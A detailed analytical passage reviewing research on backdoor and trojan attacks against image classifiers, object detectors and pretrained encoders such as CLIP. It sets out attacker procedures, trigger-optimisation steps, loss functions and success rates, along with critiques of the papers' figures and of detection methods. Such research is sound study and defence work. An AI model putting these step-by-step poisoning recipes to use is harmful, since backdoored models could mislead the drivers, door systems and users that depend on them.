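Dunnett and colleagues devised the penalty in the table to strengthen the attack. It applies to every predicted box that closely overlaps a triggered object. For Faster R-CNN it equals −log[1 − σ(s − τ)], where s is the log-odds that the network gives to the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. As the network becomes more confident in the true class, σ approaches 1 and the penalty grows without limit. Training minimises the ordinary detection loss plus a multiple λ of the penalty, which pushes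 the network to drop the true label. Only someone who controls the training can add this term, so an attacker who only contributes data can't use it. The penalty also made the attack less effective on YOLOv5.

An attacker may instead want the detector to miss the sign altogether. Faster R-CNN missed about 0.5% of the real triggered signs after plain poisoning and 62% when the penalty was added.

Physical attacks can be more reliable when the attacker controls both the training and the scene. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew a heart on signs in fluorescent ink, which is invisible until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow red. An attacker can prepare the sign and turn the trigger on only when the target approaches. The researchers took 104 photographs with the lamp and the camera five metres from the sign. Their attacks on Faster R-CNN, on the newer detector YOLOv11 and on two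 models that answer questions about images succeeded on at least 98 of them.

The attack succeeded much less often when the camera was more than 20 metres away, because the sign was too small in the picture. Yuan and colleagues argue that this does not matter, since a car makes its decision only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 20 metres in about a second and a half. If its software had already recognised the stop sign from further away and combined results over time, changing the label this late might have less effect than the single-photograph results suggest.

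Researchers have tried many other physical triggers. *LaserGuider* (2024) used laser light, which an attacker can aim at a sign from a distance. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes road tests on a Baidu Apollo vehicle and a small unmanned vehicle. In these tests, a physical trigger made the small vehicle's lane detector read a right turn as a left turn. In *DETOUR* (2026) the trigger is a mug. Its training images show the mug from several sides, at many sizes and in many parts of the scene, so that the backdoor doesn't depend on one view. Gu and colleagues had always put their trigger at the bottom of the sign, and varied only its size and its place in the photograph.

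### Trigger neurons in the last convolutional layer

The digit BadNets had filters in their first layer that appeared to detect only the trigger. Gu and colleagues looked for similar filters in the road-sign networks and found none. They suggest this is partly because the trigger appears at many sizes and angles. A 5 by 5 filter can match a bright pixel that never changes, but a yellow square may be a few pixels wide in one photograph and dozens in another. The network probably detects edges and patches of colour first, then combines them over several layers to detect the square.

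Gu and colleagues found a sign of the trigger in the last convolutional layer. They averaged each neuron's activation over clean images and over images with the trigger, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons stood out in the random-target BadNet. They describe these neurons as active if and only if the trigger is present, while the other neurons appeared unaffected.

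Averages can't fully support the words "if and only if", because a neuron that responds strongly to a few clean images and not at all to the rest can have an average close to zero. The attacker later amplifies these neurons, and the results indicate that they do respond to some clean signs.

### Retraining the US network for Swedish signs

In the transfer experiment, the attacker publishes a US BadNet as a teacher model. A user downloads it and builds a student model to sort Swedish signs into five classes: information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other. The user keeps the convolutional layers, enlarges the output layer from three classes to five, and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on only clean Swedish images.

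For comparison, Gu and colleagues built a second student in the same way from a US network without the backdoor. They tested both students on Swedish signs with and without the trigger. Accuracies are in per cent and losses in percentage points. A negative loss means that accuracy rose.

| Class | Honest student, clean | Honest student, triggered | Honest student, loss | Infected student, clean | Infected student, triggered | Infected student, loss |
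|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 71.9 | −2.4 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 11.6 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 50.5 | 4.8 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 22.3 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.4 | 4.3 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 8.3 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 50.8 | 17.3 | 63.5 | 40.9 | 22.6 |
| Other | 59.3 | 56.9 | 2.4 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Average | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |

On signs without the trigger, the backdoored student model was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the clean one, so ordinary validation would give the user no reason to suspect a backdoor. The difference is probably due to chance, since a backdoor is unlikely to help classify Swedish signs, and accuracy rose in some classes and fell in others.

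The trigger lowered the infected student's accuracy by 13.3 points (74.9 − 61.6). It lowered the honest student's accuracy by 2.5 points because the sticker makes some signs harder to read. The remaining 10.8 points of the infected student's drop depend on the backdoor. On triggered signs alone, the gap between the two students is smaller, at 8.6 points (70.2 − 61.6), because the infected student started from a higher clean accuracy.

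The results on warning signs show why this comparison is necessary. With the trigger present, the infected student lost 22.6 points, but the honest student lost 17.3, so most of that loss did not come from the backdoor. On mandatory signs, the infected student lost 22.3 points and the honest one only 4.8.

The backdoor survives because retraining doesn't change the weights of the convolutional layers, which detect the trigger. Any given image therefore produces the same activations in those layers before and after retraining. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the trigger neurons also became active on Swedish signs that carried the trigger. This was not certain in advance, because the neurons had learned to detect the trigger only on US signs.

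Clean retraining also does little to reduce these neurons' influence on the new layers. Let a_j be the activation of a trigger neuron, and w_ij the weight that connects it to neuron i in the first fully connected layer. Training changes this weight in proportion to the gradient ∂L/∂w_ij = δ_i a_j, where δ_i is the rate at which the loss changes with neuron i's input. If the trigger neuron is inactive on a clean image, a_j is zero and so is the gradient. If it is inactive on every clean image, the weight keeps roughly the random value it had when retraining began.

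When the trigger then appears, a_j becomes large and the trigger neurons send strong signals through weights that training never adjusted. These signals disturb the student's class scores and cause errors. The errors don't lead to a label of the attacker's choice, because the five Swedish classes don't include "speed limit" and the user replaced the fully connected layers, which contained the weights connecting the trigger neurons to particular labels.

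The attack on the student is therefore untargeted, and Gu and colleagues measure it by lost accuracy. They do not report which wrong labels the student gave. If the disturbance is similar for every triggered image, many of the errors could fall into the same class. But the attacker could not know in advance which class, since it would depend on the random values in the user's new layers. Later attackers designed teacher models to produce a chosen label in the student as well.

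### Strengthening the backdoor, and the 25% figure

The untargeted attack is weak, because the student still classifies 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. Gu and colleagues tried to strengthen it before publishing the teacher by multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by a factor k between 1 and 100. This should make the neurons activate more strongly whenever the trigger appears, and so disrupt the student more. For each k, they made a new US teacher and built a new Swedish student from it.

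| k | Clean accuracy (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) | Loss when the trigger is added (points) | Gap to the honest student on triggered signs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 39.4 |

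The two accuracy columns come from the paper. The other two are calculated from them by subtraction, using 70.2% as the honest student's accuracy on triggered signs.

The best-known figure from this experiment is in the abstract of the 2017 paper, which says that the backdoor can survive retraining and "cause a drop in accuracy of 25% on average". The abstract doesn't mention the strengthening step. The figure comes from the row for k = 20, where the strengthened student classifies 45.1% of triggered signs correctly and the clean student 70.2%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points. Without strengthening, the gap is 8.6 points.

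Of the 25.1-point gap, 4.4 points don't depend on the trigger, because at k = 20 the student is that much less accurate than the honest one even on clean signs. The remaining 20.7 points are the accuracy the strengthened student loses to the trigger beyond the 2.5 points the honest student loses.

At k = 20, the attack lowers clean accuracy by more than the 3% that Gu and colleagues report. Their table shows a drop of 4.4 points from the honest student (72.7% to 68.3%) and 6.6 points from the infected student before strengthening (74.9% to 68.3%). Clean accuracy does fall by three points between k = 10 and k = 20, from 71.3% to 68.3%, but triggered accuracy falls by only 4.6 points over the same step.

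A factor of 10 looks like a better choice for the attacker. With it, the student is only 1.4 points worse than the honest one on clean signs, but 20.5 points worse on triggered signs. Raising k above 50 mostly makes the student worse at reading all signs, while the loss from adding the trigger stays at about 28 points.

The strengthening step tests cause and effect, which the inspection of the digit filters did not. When Gu and colleagues changed specific neurons, the response to the trigger also changed, so the trigger neurons help to cause the errors.

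But the fall in clean accuracy shows that these neurons are not used only for the trigger. The 2017 paper describes multiplying only the input weights, while the journal version describes multiplying both the weights and the biases, yet both report the same results. If the attacker multiplies both by k, the neuron's new activation is φ(k(wa + b)), where a is the input from the previous layer. Since φ is the ReLU, this is k times the old activation, so a neuron that was at zero stays at zero.

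Clean accuracy on Swedish signs fell steadily from 74.9% to 59.4% as the trigger neurons were strengthened. If those neurons had been inactive on all clean signs, strengthening them would have left the signs' features unchanged, and accuracy would have varied only by chance from one student to the next. At least some of the neurons must therefore respond to something in ordinary Swedish signs. If the attacker multiplied only the weights, strengthening could also have activated previously inactive neurons, because a larger weighted input can overcome a negative bias.

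The attacker also needs the teacher to pass validation on its own task, but Gu and colleagues do not report the strengthened teachers' accuracy on US signs. If the amplified neurons also respond to some clean US signs, a user who tested the downloaded model before retraining it might notice lower accuracy.

### If the user retrains more of the network

The transfer result depends on the user not retraining the convolutional layers. Gu and colleagues defend this assumption by citing common practice at the time. Researchers had shown that fixed convolutional layers could give excellent results with little computation, and one group had recently used the approach for Chinese road signs.

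BadNets does not test retraining every layer, which is another common way to adapt a network. The result is hard to predict from theory alone. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every clean image passes back no gradient, so its own weights would hardly change. But the layers before it would change as they adapted to Swedish signs, and they might stop producing the inputs that activate it. The trigger neurons also seem to respond to some clean signs, so training could alter them directly.

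The experiment also covers only one pair of closely related tasks and one detector, and the papers report no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The triggers on the Swedish signs were digital, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real Post-it note would have had the same effect on the student. The papers don't examine how the amount of Swedish training data affects the backdoor.

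*Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* (2025) later tested object detectors on about 11,800 real-world frames in which a T-shirt or a hat was the trigger. The attack made the box around a person disappear, and it still succeeded 78% of the time on average after transfer learning on the CenterNet detector. This attack was easier than the one in the Swedish experiment, because making a detector ignore a person does not depend on which other classes the student model has.

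Dunnett and colleagues tried a different kind of retraining, in which the user keeps the same task and continues training the infected detector on 50 or 100 clean images of traffic signs, about 2% or 4% of the training set. They repeated each test ten times with different images. They also tried a variant of training that searches for solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. In most cases, their attack for making signs disappear still succeeded more than 40% of the time. Among the backdoors that change labels, the one installed by plain poisoning generally survived better than the one installed with the penalty.

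These tests used far less data than a user would normally have for a new task, and the classes stayed the same, so fitting the new data required little change to the detector. They show that a short round of clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor from a road-sign detector. Full retraining on a large Swedish dataset could still produce a different result.

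## Face recognition: a published model altered without its training data

Gu and colleagues needed training data to poison their digit and road-sign networks. Publishers of trained networks often withhold that data for privacy or copyright reasons. In 2017, and again in a 2018 conference paper, Liu and colleagues at Purdue University described how an attacker can put a backdoor into a published network without any of its training images.

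The main example was VGG-FACE, a public network with 38 layers that matches a photograph of a face to one of 2,622 people. The attacker alters the network so that it identifies any face as one chosen person when the photograph has a small stamp on it.

Liu and colleagues first tried continuing to train the network on stamped faces from a public dataset, all labelled as the target. The altered network then gave the target label to 99% of stamped faces of people outside its original training data, but to only 36% of stamped faces of people in it. The second figure was lower because small changes to the weights could not override what the network had already learned about those people. The attack that worked has three stages.

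### Trigger, stand-in faces, retraining

The attacker begins by choosing the shape and position of the trigger. This choice takes the form of a mask M, which is 1 for pixels the trigger may use and 0 elsewhere. The attacker also chooses a neuron in one of the middle layers. Some neurons hardly respond to anything inside the mask, so Liu and colleagues pick the neuron t with the largest sum Σ_j |W_jt|, where W_jt is the weight that connects it to neuron j in the previous layer. They then fill the mask with random pixel values, set the rest of the image x to zero, and repeat four steps:

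1. Compute the neuron's activation f_t(x) and the cost (v − f_t(x))², where v is a high target value such as 100.
2. Compute the gradient Δ of this cost with respect to the pixels.
3. Multiply Δ by M, so that pixels outside the mask do not change.
4. Replace x with x − ηΔ, where η is the step size.

The attack uses gradients to change the pixels until they form a pattern that strongly activates the neuron. The weights, which gradients adjust in ordinary training, stay fixed during this step.

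The second stage replaces the missing training data. For each of the 2,622 people, the attacker starts from an average of many public face photographs and adjusts all its pixels until the network identifies the image as that person with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the person. It also contains sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the network might learn as features during retraining. To smooth them out, the attacker replaces the image x with the y that minimises E(x, y) + λV(y), where E is half the sum of the squared differences between x and y, V measures how much neighbouring pixels in y differ, and λ sets the weight given to V. In one test, smoothing raised the altered network's clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%. The paper's text gives the gain as 2.7 points, but these figures differ by 1.7.

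In the third stage, the attacker uses each stand-in image twice, once labelled as the person it represents and once with the trigger and the target label, so half of the retraining set is poisoned. The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. This strengthens the path from that neuron to the target label and reduces other weights leading to the target, so that faces without the trigger are not given that label too.

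The neuron has to be in a middle layer because neurons near the input receive signals from only a small part of the trigger, and a neuron near the output leaves few layers to retrain. When Liu and colleagues computed the trigger for the target's output neuron instead, no layers were left to retrain, and the trigger worked on only 18.7% of known faces. With an internal neuron and otherwise identical settings, it worked on all of them.

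### Fitting the trigger to the network

In the digit attack, Gu and colleagues chose a bright pixel as the trigger before training, which then produced filters that detected it. This was possible because they retrained the network's early layers on real data. Liu and colleagues leave the early layers unchanged, so they start from an existing neuron and compute a trigger that activates it. The attacker can still choose the trigger's outline, position and transparency, but the optimisation determines its colours.

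An arbitrary logo worked poorly because it slightly changes the activations of many neurons without strongly activating any. To turn these small changes into the target label, the attacker has to increase many weights that the network also uses for ordinary faces. Liu and colleagues tested this, assuming the attacker had some of the training data. They found the neurons that responded most to the logo and increased the weights from those neurons to the output. Clean accuracy fell to 65%, and the attack succeeded only 64% of the time.

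They also compared the most connected neuron in a layer with one chosen at random:

| | Random neuron | Most connected neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before and after computing the trigger | 0 and 0 | 0 and 107.06 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 57.3 | 71.7 |
| Attack success, people the network knows (%) | 47.4 | 91.6 |
| Attack success, strangers (%) | 99.7 | 100 |

The trigger computed for the random neuron did not activate that neuron, so it was probably little better than an arbitrary pattern. It still worked on nearly everyone the network had not been trained to recognize. The original network has low confidence in any answer for these people, so the backdoor has little to override. The advantage of a well-computed trigger is that it also works on people the network was trained to recognize, and reduces clean accuracy less.

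Pang and colleagues later compared computed and fixed triggers when the attacker does have training data. With an opaque 3 by 3 trigger on CIFAR-10, the computed trigger succeeded every time and the fixed one 94.5% of the time. At 80% transparency, the rates fell to 91.5% and 72.4%. A fixed trigger is therefore a serious handicap mainly for an attacker who lacks the data or wants the trigger to be faint. On the larger ImageNet photographs, faint triggers failed whether fixed or computed, but an attack that optimises the trigger and the network together succeeded 96.6% of the time.

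### Accuracy, size, shape and transparency

In their main result, Liu and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on 95.5% of stamped images from the network's original dataset and on all stamped images from an outside dataset of different people. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points, from 78.0% to 75.4%. The paper's text gives 75.4% as the unaltered network's accuracy, but its detailed results show that this is the accuracy after the attack. They list 75.4% with a loss of 2.6 points, and a different altered network at 78.0% with no loss.

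The detailed results, in per cent, show how much depends on the trigger:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success, original images | Attack success, outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 71.7 | 86.8 | 100 |
| Apple logo | 75.4 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Watermark | 74.8 | 59.1 | 100 |
| 4% of the image | 55.2 | 71.5 | 100 |
| 7% of the image | 72.0 | 98.8 | 100 |
| 10% of the image | 78.0 | 100 | 100 |
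| Opaque | 72.0 | 98.8 | 100 |
| 30% transparent | 71.7 | 86.8 | 100 |
| 50% transparent | 72.0 | 59.2 | 98.7 |
| 70% transparent | 71.8 | 36.2 | 91.0 |

The main result comes from the Apple logo, an outline filled with computed colours. A plain square reduced clean accuracy by 6.4 points, which a careful user might notice. The watermark worked less well on known people because it spreads thinly across the image. Liu and colleagues suggest that its weaker signals are often lost in layers that pass on only the highest activation in each region.

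When the trigger covered only 4% of the image, accuracy on clean images fell by 22.8 points, perhaps because a weak signal needs larger changes to the weights. Making the trigger more transparent barely affected clean accuracy but greatly reduced the attack's success on known people.

The paper lists the trigger in its main result as 70% transparent, which is hard to reconcile with its detailed tests, where a trigger with that transparency succeeded 36.2% of the time. The square's results in the shape comparison exactly match those for 30% transparency, so the logo was probably also 30% transparent, or 70% opaque. The instructions for Liu and colleagues' released code define a transparency of 0 as a solid trigger and 1 as no trigger.

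The attacker can also make the altered network look better than the original. Liu and colleagues added the evaluation dataset to the retraining data, which raised accuracy on that dataset to 79.6%, above the original network's 78.0%. They acknowledge that the gain reflects overfitting, but someone choosing a model by its published score might prefer the altered copy. The attack became less reliable on images of known people, succeeding on 67.2% of them, but still worked on 98.3% of outside images.

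Blurring each picture before classifying it gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues prepared for this defence by training the network to misclassify blurred clean faces, so that blurring would also reduce the user's accuracy. With a 4 by 4 smoothing window, clean accuracy fell by 3 points and attack success for known people fell by 19, to 67%. These figures don't support their conclusion that blurring reduces the two by similar amounts. For strangers, who matter most if the network controls a door, attack success stayed at 100%.

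### Less than a day, or three and a half

Liu and colleagues' timings for altering the face network add up to about 87 hours, or just over three and a half days. Computing the trigger took 12.7 minutes, reconstructing the faces 5,000 minutes and retraining 218 minutes. They nevertheless write that the attack can alter a very complex network within a single day. Their conference slides give "several days" for the face network, on a laptop without a graphics processor.

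The claim does hold for the four other networks they altered. The speech and age networks took about seven hours each, and the networks for judging the attitude of a sentence and for steering a simulated car took less than two hours each. The face network took much longer because the attacker has to reconstruct a face for every person the network can identify, at nearly two minutes each. These reconstructions don't depend on one another, so an attacker with several computers could divide the work. Even on one laptop, a few days is short compared with the weeks or months the original training may take.

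### From age to gender

In the 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives transfer learning. They put a backdoor into a network that estimates age from a face, then retrained only the last two layers to classify gender, as a user might. The gender classifier therefore keeps most of the layers that the attacker retrained.

| Student built from | Accuracy on clean faces (%) | Accuracy on stamped faces (%) |
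|---|---|---|
| Honest age network | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| Altered age network | 76.2 | 56.0 |

The stamp lowered the unaltered student's accuracy by 1.9 points and the altered student's by 20.2, so about 18 points of the loss come from the backdoor. On clean faces, their accuracy differs by only half a point.

The altered student classified 56% of stamped faces correctly, only 6 points better than guessing, which is right half the time with two classes of equal size. On clean faces it did 26.2 points better than guessing, so the stamp removed more than three quarters of its advantage.

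Liu and colleagues do not report the results for each gender, so it is unclear from the average how the student model goes wrong. It may answer almost at random when the stamp is present, or it may give nearly every stamped face the same gender. In the second case, its accuracy would roughly equal that gender's share of the test set, and the attack would be close to a targeted one. Because the original target label no longer exists, Liu and colleagues count the attack as successful on the basis of the fall in accuracy, as Gu and colleagues did for Swedish signs.

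In their 2019 journal paper, Gu and colleagues write that Liu and colleagues "only study the fully outsourced training setting". This is wrong, because the 2018 paper they cite includes the age-to-gender transfer experiment, and nobody hires the attacker to train anything in its main attack. The mistake may have arisen because the evaluation in Liu and colleagues' 2017 technical report has no transfer experiment.

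Later tests suggest that computed triggers survive light retraining much better than heavy retraining. When Pang and colleagues retrained only the classifier at the end of a CIFAR-10 network, attack success with a computed trigger fell from 91.5% to 89.6%. Retraining every layer reduced it to 27.1%. Computed triggers also worked less well than fixed ones after transfer to a new dataset. After transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, the computed trigger succeeded 26.9% of the time and a fixed one 77.0%. Pang and colleagues suggest that a trigger closely fitted to one network and dataset may not suit another.

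### Counting the wrong answers

Liu and colleagues proposed a way to detect their own attack. A tester counts how often the network wrongly predicts each label. In the original face network, the errors were spread almost evenly across labels. In the altered network, they peaked at label 14, the attacker's target. Liu and colleagues attribute this to retraining, which they say makes the network more likely to give the target label in general. They report similar patterns in their other altered models, but give no detection rate and no threshold for calling a peak suspicious.

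The paper also doesn't specify which pictures produced the errors. If they included stamped pictures, the peak is expected, because the attack is designed to send those to label 14. A user who doesn't know the trigger could not repeat a test that uses stamped pictures.

Clean pictures alone might still produce a visible peak. The altered network misclassifies 24.6% of them, and the original misclassifies 22.0%. If all the extra errors went to the target label, that label would receive about 10% of the altered network's errors, compared with about 0.04% if the errors were spread evenly over all 2,622 people. A peak of that size would be easy to see on a chart, but it would be far short of the majority of errors that Liu and colleagues predict.

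The fewer errors a backdoor causes on clean images, the less evidence a tester has of its target class. The face network with the 10% trigger lost no clean accuracy, so it may have had no extra errors to reveal the target. The single-target digit BadNets made only 45 to 67 errors per 10,000 clean digits, too few to show a slight preference for one class.

Some backdoors have no single target label. The all-to-all digit attack spreads its wrong labels over all ten classes, and the random-target attack on road signs has no fixed wrong label. *CUBA* (2025) presents a newer untargeted attack and argues that most defences fail against such attacks because they rely on finding one consistent wrong label. It also describes all earlier backdoors as targeted, although the random-target attack on road signs dates from 2017.

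False alarms are also possible, because a clean network may favour a class that was common in its training data or that resembles many others. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes "natural" trojans, mistaken shortcuts that networks learn without any attacker, such as always associating cows with grass.

To overcome the shortage of errors, later researchers altered clean pictures until the network misclassified them, without steering it towards any particular class, and counted the wrong labels. In *CatchBackdoor* (2021), networks with backdoors gave most altered digits the attacker's target label, while the labels from networks without backdoors stayed fairly even. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that at least 40% of errors provoked this way in ten-class networks with backdoors fell on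 the target label, compared with the 11% expected from an even spread over the nine wrong classes. The suggested reason is that searching for a change that causes an error tends to activate the same neurons as the trigger.

This pattern depends on how the attacker installed the backdoor. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained on poisoned data with networks whose weights the attacker had edited directly. Provoked errors favoured the target label in the poisoned networks but not in the edited ones.

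*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) casts doubt on the method more generally. In its tests on CIFAR-10 networks with several types of trigger, the provoked errors were spread over many classes, and the target label was among the least common. This contradicts the 2022 result, so a tester who finds no dominant label cannot conclude that the network is clean. A dominant label is still a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the trigger.

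Trigger inversion tries to recover both the trigger and the target label. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried it on these altered face networks, among others, in *Neural Cleanse*. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* later judged it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, although it needs far more computation than statistical checks of the weights.

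## Pre-trained models: backdoors built for reuse and how they could reach users

The backdoors that passed into the Swedish road-sign classifier and the gender classifier made those student models less accurate, but the attacker could not choose which wrong answer they gave, because the students no longer had the target label. Later attackers solved this problem by tying the trigger to the features of a class instead of its label. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, called the result a latent backdoor. It is inactive in the teacher model and becomes active when a user trains a student model that includes the chosen class.

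### Targeting a class the teacher does not have

Suppose an attacker wants a company's door camera to mistake them for a particular employee. The company plans to build its face recogniser from a public network that identifies celebrities. The employee is not a celebrity, so the teacher has no label for the attacker to aim at. But an attacker who has photographs of the employee can prepare the teacher in five steps:

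1. Replace the teacher's last layer and retrain the network to tell the employee from other people.
2. Choose a layer K, and compute a trigger that makes photographs of other people produce activations at that layer similar to the employee's.
3. Adjust the weights to bring those activations closer still.
4. Put the original last layer back, so that the network again lists only celebrities.
5. Publish the network, and advise users to keep at least the first K layers fixed.

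Let F_K(x) be the activations at layer K for image x, and let A(x) be the same image with the trigger Δ pasted in a fixed position. D is the mean squared difference between two sets of activations. Step 2 finds the Δ that minimises the sum of D(F_K(A(x)), F_K(x_t)) over the attacker's images x and the target's images x_t. Step 3 keeps Δ fixed and trains the weights to lower

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ D(F_K(A(x)), φ),

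where φ is the average of the target's activations at layer K. The first term is the ordinary classification loss for image x with its true label y. The second pulls triggered images towards the target class, and λ sets its weight.

The student model copies the first K layers unchanged. Its user then trains the later layers on clean photographs to recognize the employee from the activations at layer K. This completes the backdoor, because a triggered photograph of anyone else produces nearly the same activations at that layer, and the later layers label it with the employee's name however the user trained them.

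Yao and colleagues tested four student tasks. The trigger was a computed square covering 4% of the image, and the attacker had either one photograph of the target class or between 3 and 50. The results are percentages.

| Teacher's task | Student's task | Attack success, several photographs | Attack success, one photograph | Clean accuracy, infected teacher | Clean accuracy, honest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
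| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| German road signs | US road signs | 100 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Faces | 65 other people's faces | 100 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Faces | 520 people's irises | 100 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

The clean accuracies in the table are for the attacks that used several photographs. Yao and colleagues describe them as comparable to those of students without the backdoor, but the face student's accuracy was 5.6 points lower. A user who builds only one student has no backdoor-free version to compare it with, so might not notice the drop. The attacker has to compute the trigger rather than pick a pattern at random. On road signs, each of 100 random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time.

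In these tests the attacker's photographs came from the same source as the student's training data. Yao and colleagues also tried photographs that an outsider could get. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with smartphone pictures of US stop signs, 90.8% with irises cropped from five online portraits, and 99.8% with ten online pictures of a politician. An attacker who doesn't know which politician will matter can put several backdoors into one teacher, but with nine targets the success rate fell to 60%. Only the photographs of the target were more realistic in these later tests, as the trigger was still a square in the corner of the image rather than a sticker on a sign or a face.

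### How many layers the student retrains

The argument for the latent backdoor depends on the first K layers staying fixed. In the face experiment, Yao and colleagues put the backdoor at layer 14 of 16. It succeeded every time when the student kept the first 14 or 15 layers, but the success rate fell to zero when the student retrained any layer before the 14th.

An attacker would therefore prefer to use an earlier layer. Yao and colleagues had little success with this, because early convolutional layers have so many activations that the optimisation often failed to converge. The earliest layer that worked was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one. In the face network it was the first fully connected layer, so a user who kept only the convolutional layers, as in the Swedish experiment, would have replaced it and probably removed the backdoor.

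The attacker's advice about which layers to keep would not look suspicious, because tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time recommended retraining only the last layer. Retraining more layers can also make the model less accurate when the user has little data. In the face experiment, the more layers the student retrained, the lower its clean accuracy.

### A trigger made to order

A latent backdoor requires the attacker to guess a class that the student will contain. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019) removed that requirement in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*. Their attacker trains the convolutional layers that users will download together with a private generator network that turns any picture into a small trigger. To make a student label a daisy as a tulip, the attacker gives the generator a picture of a tulip and pastes the resulting patch on the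 daisy. The attacker can choose the target after the student is in use.

The training loss is (1 − α) times the loss on ordinary images plus α times the loss on images with a generated patch, whose target label is that of the picture fed into the generator. With α at 0.001 and later 0.0001, almost all the weight is on ordinary accuracy. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the clean accuracy of a VGG16 network altered this way fell from 73.4% to 72.4%, and the network gave the attacker's label to 50.3% of patched images. The smaller MobileNet-V2 lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gave the attacker's label to only 31.0% of patched images. Ji and colleagues suggest that large networks have more spare capacity for the second task.

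They then built a student model from the altered VGG16 network to classify five kinds of flower, training only new final layers. It classified 91.56% of clean images correctly, compared with 91.70% for a student of the unaltered network. On images with a patch, it gave the attacker's label 38.15% of the time, compared with 3.14% for the other student on the same images.

The attack is thus much less reliable than a latent backdoor, but it does more than make the student guess at random. A network that guessed evenly among five flowers would give the attacker's label 20% of the time. Ji and colleagues do not report how many patched flowers the altered student still classified correctly, so the total share misclassified could be higher than 38%.

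Retraining every layer at the learning rate that gave the best clean accuracy weakened this trojan, but the attack still succeeded between 17% and 29% of the time. A higher learning rate removed the trojan but made the classifier worse. Unlike in the face experiment, retraining the whole network at a suitable rate improved clean accuracy, to 95.24%, so a user with enough computing power would have a reason to do it anyway.

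### Encoders trained without class labels

Many image classifiers now start from an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector but does not assign it a class. Developers train encoders without class labels, for example by teaching them to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A user can train a small classifier on the image vectors. They can also classify pictures without further training, by writing a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and choosing the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification.

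In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) adapted the idea of the latent backdoor to such encoders. The attacker needs some unlabelled images and at least one photograph r of the target class, which can come from the internet. Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the altered one, x an unlabelled image, x ⊕ e the same image with the trigger, and s the cosine similarity between two vectors. The attacker trains f′ to maximise a weighted sum of three averages:

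- s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)), so that every triggered image resembles the target photograph;
- s(f′(r), f(r)), so that the target photograph keeps its original meaning;
- s(f′(x), f(x)), so that ordinary images keep theirs.

Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn. Removing either the first or the third cut attack success from 99.7% to about 9%, and removing the second cut it to 59%. Removing the third also lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 50%.

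With encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded between 98.6% and 99.7% of the time on three new tasks, classifying road signs, house numbers and everyday objects. The house-number result is less impressive because the target digit was the most common one in that dataset, and a classifier built on a clean encoder already assigned that digit to 37.5% of the triggered images.

The attack's success depends on the student classifying the target photograph correctly. With one picture of a truck, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. With two other truck pictures, which the student misclassified, it succeeded 11.6% and 0.2% of the time when each was used alone. Using all three raised the rate to 99.2%, so an attacker can guard against a bad choice by collecting a few more photographs.

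Jia and colleagues also altered copies of two published encoders, one from Google and the other CLIP's image encoder. The trigger was a white square covering about 5% of the picture. Classifiers trained on the altered encoders gave images with the trigger the attacker's label at least 98.9% of the time. Their accuracy on clean images was at most half a percentage point below that of classifiers trained on the original encoders. In zero-shot classification, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. However, two of the three zero-shot classifiers were too inaccurate to rely on, with clean accuracies of about 30% on road signs and 11% on house numbers.

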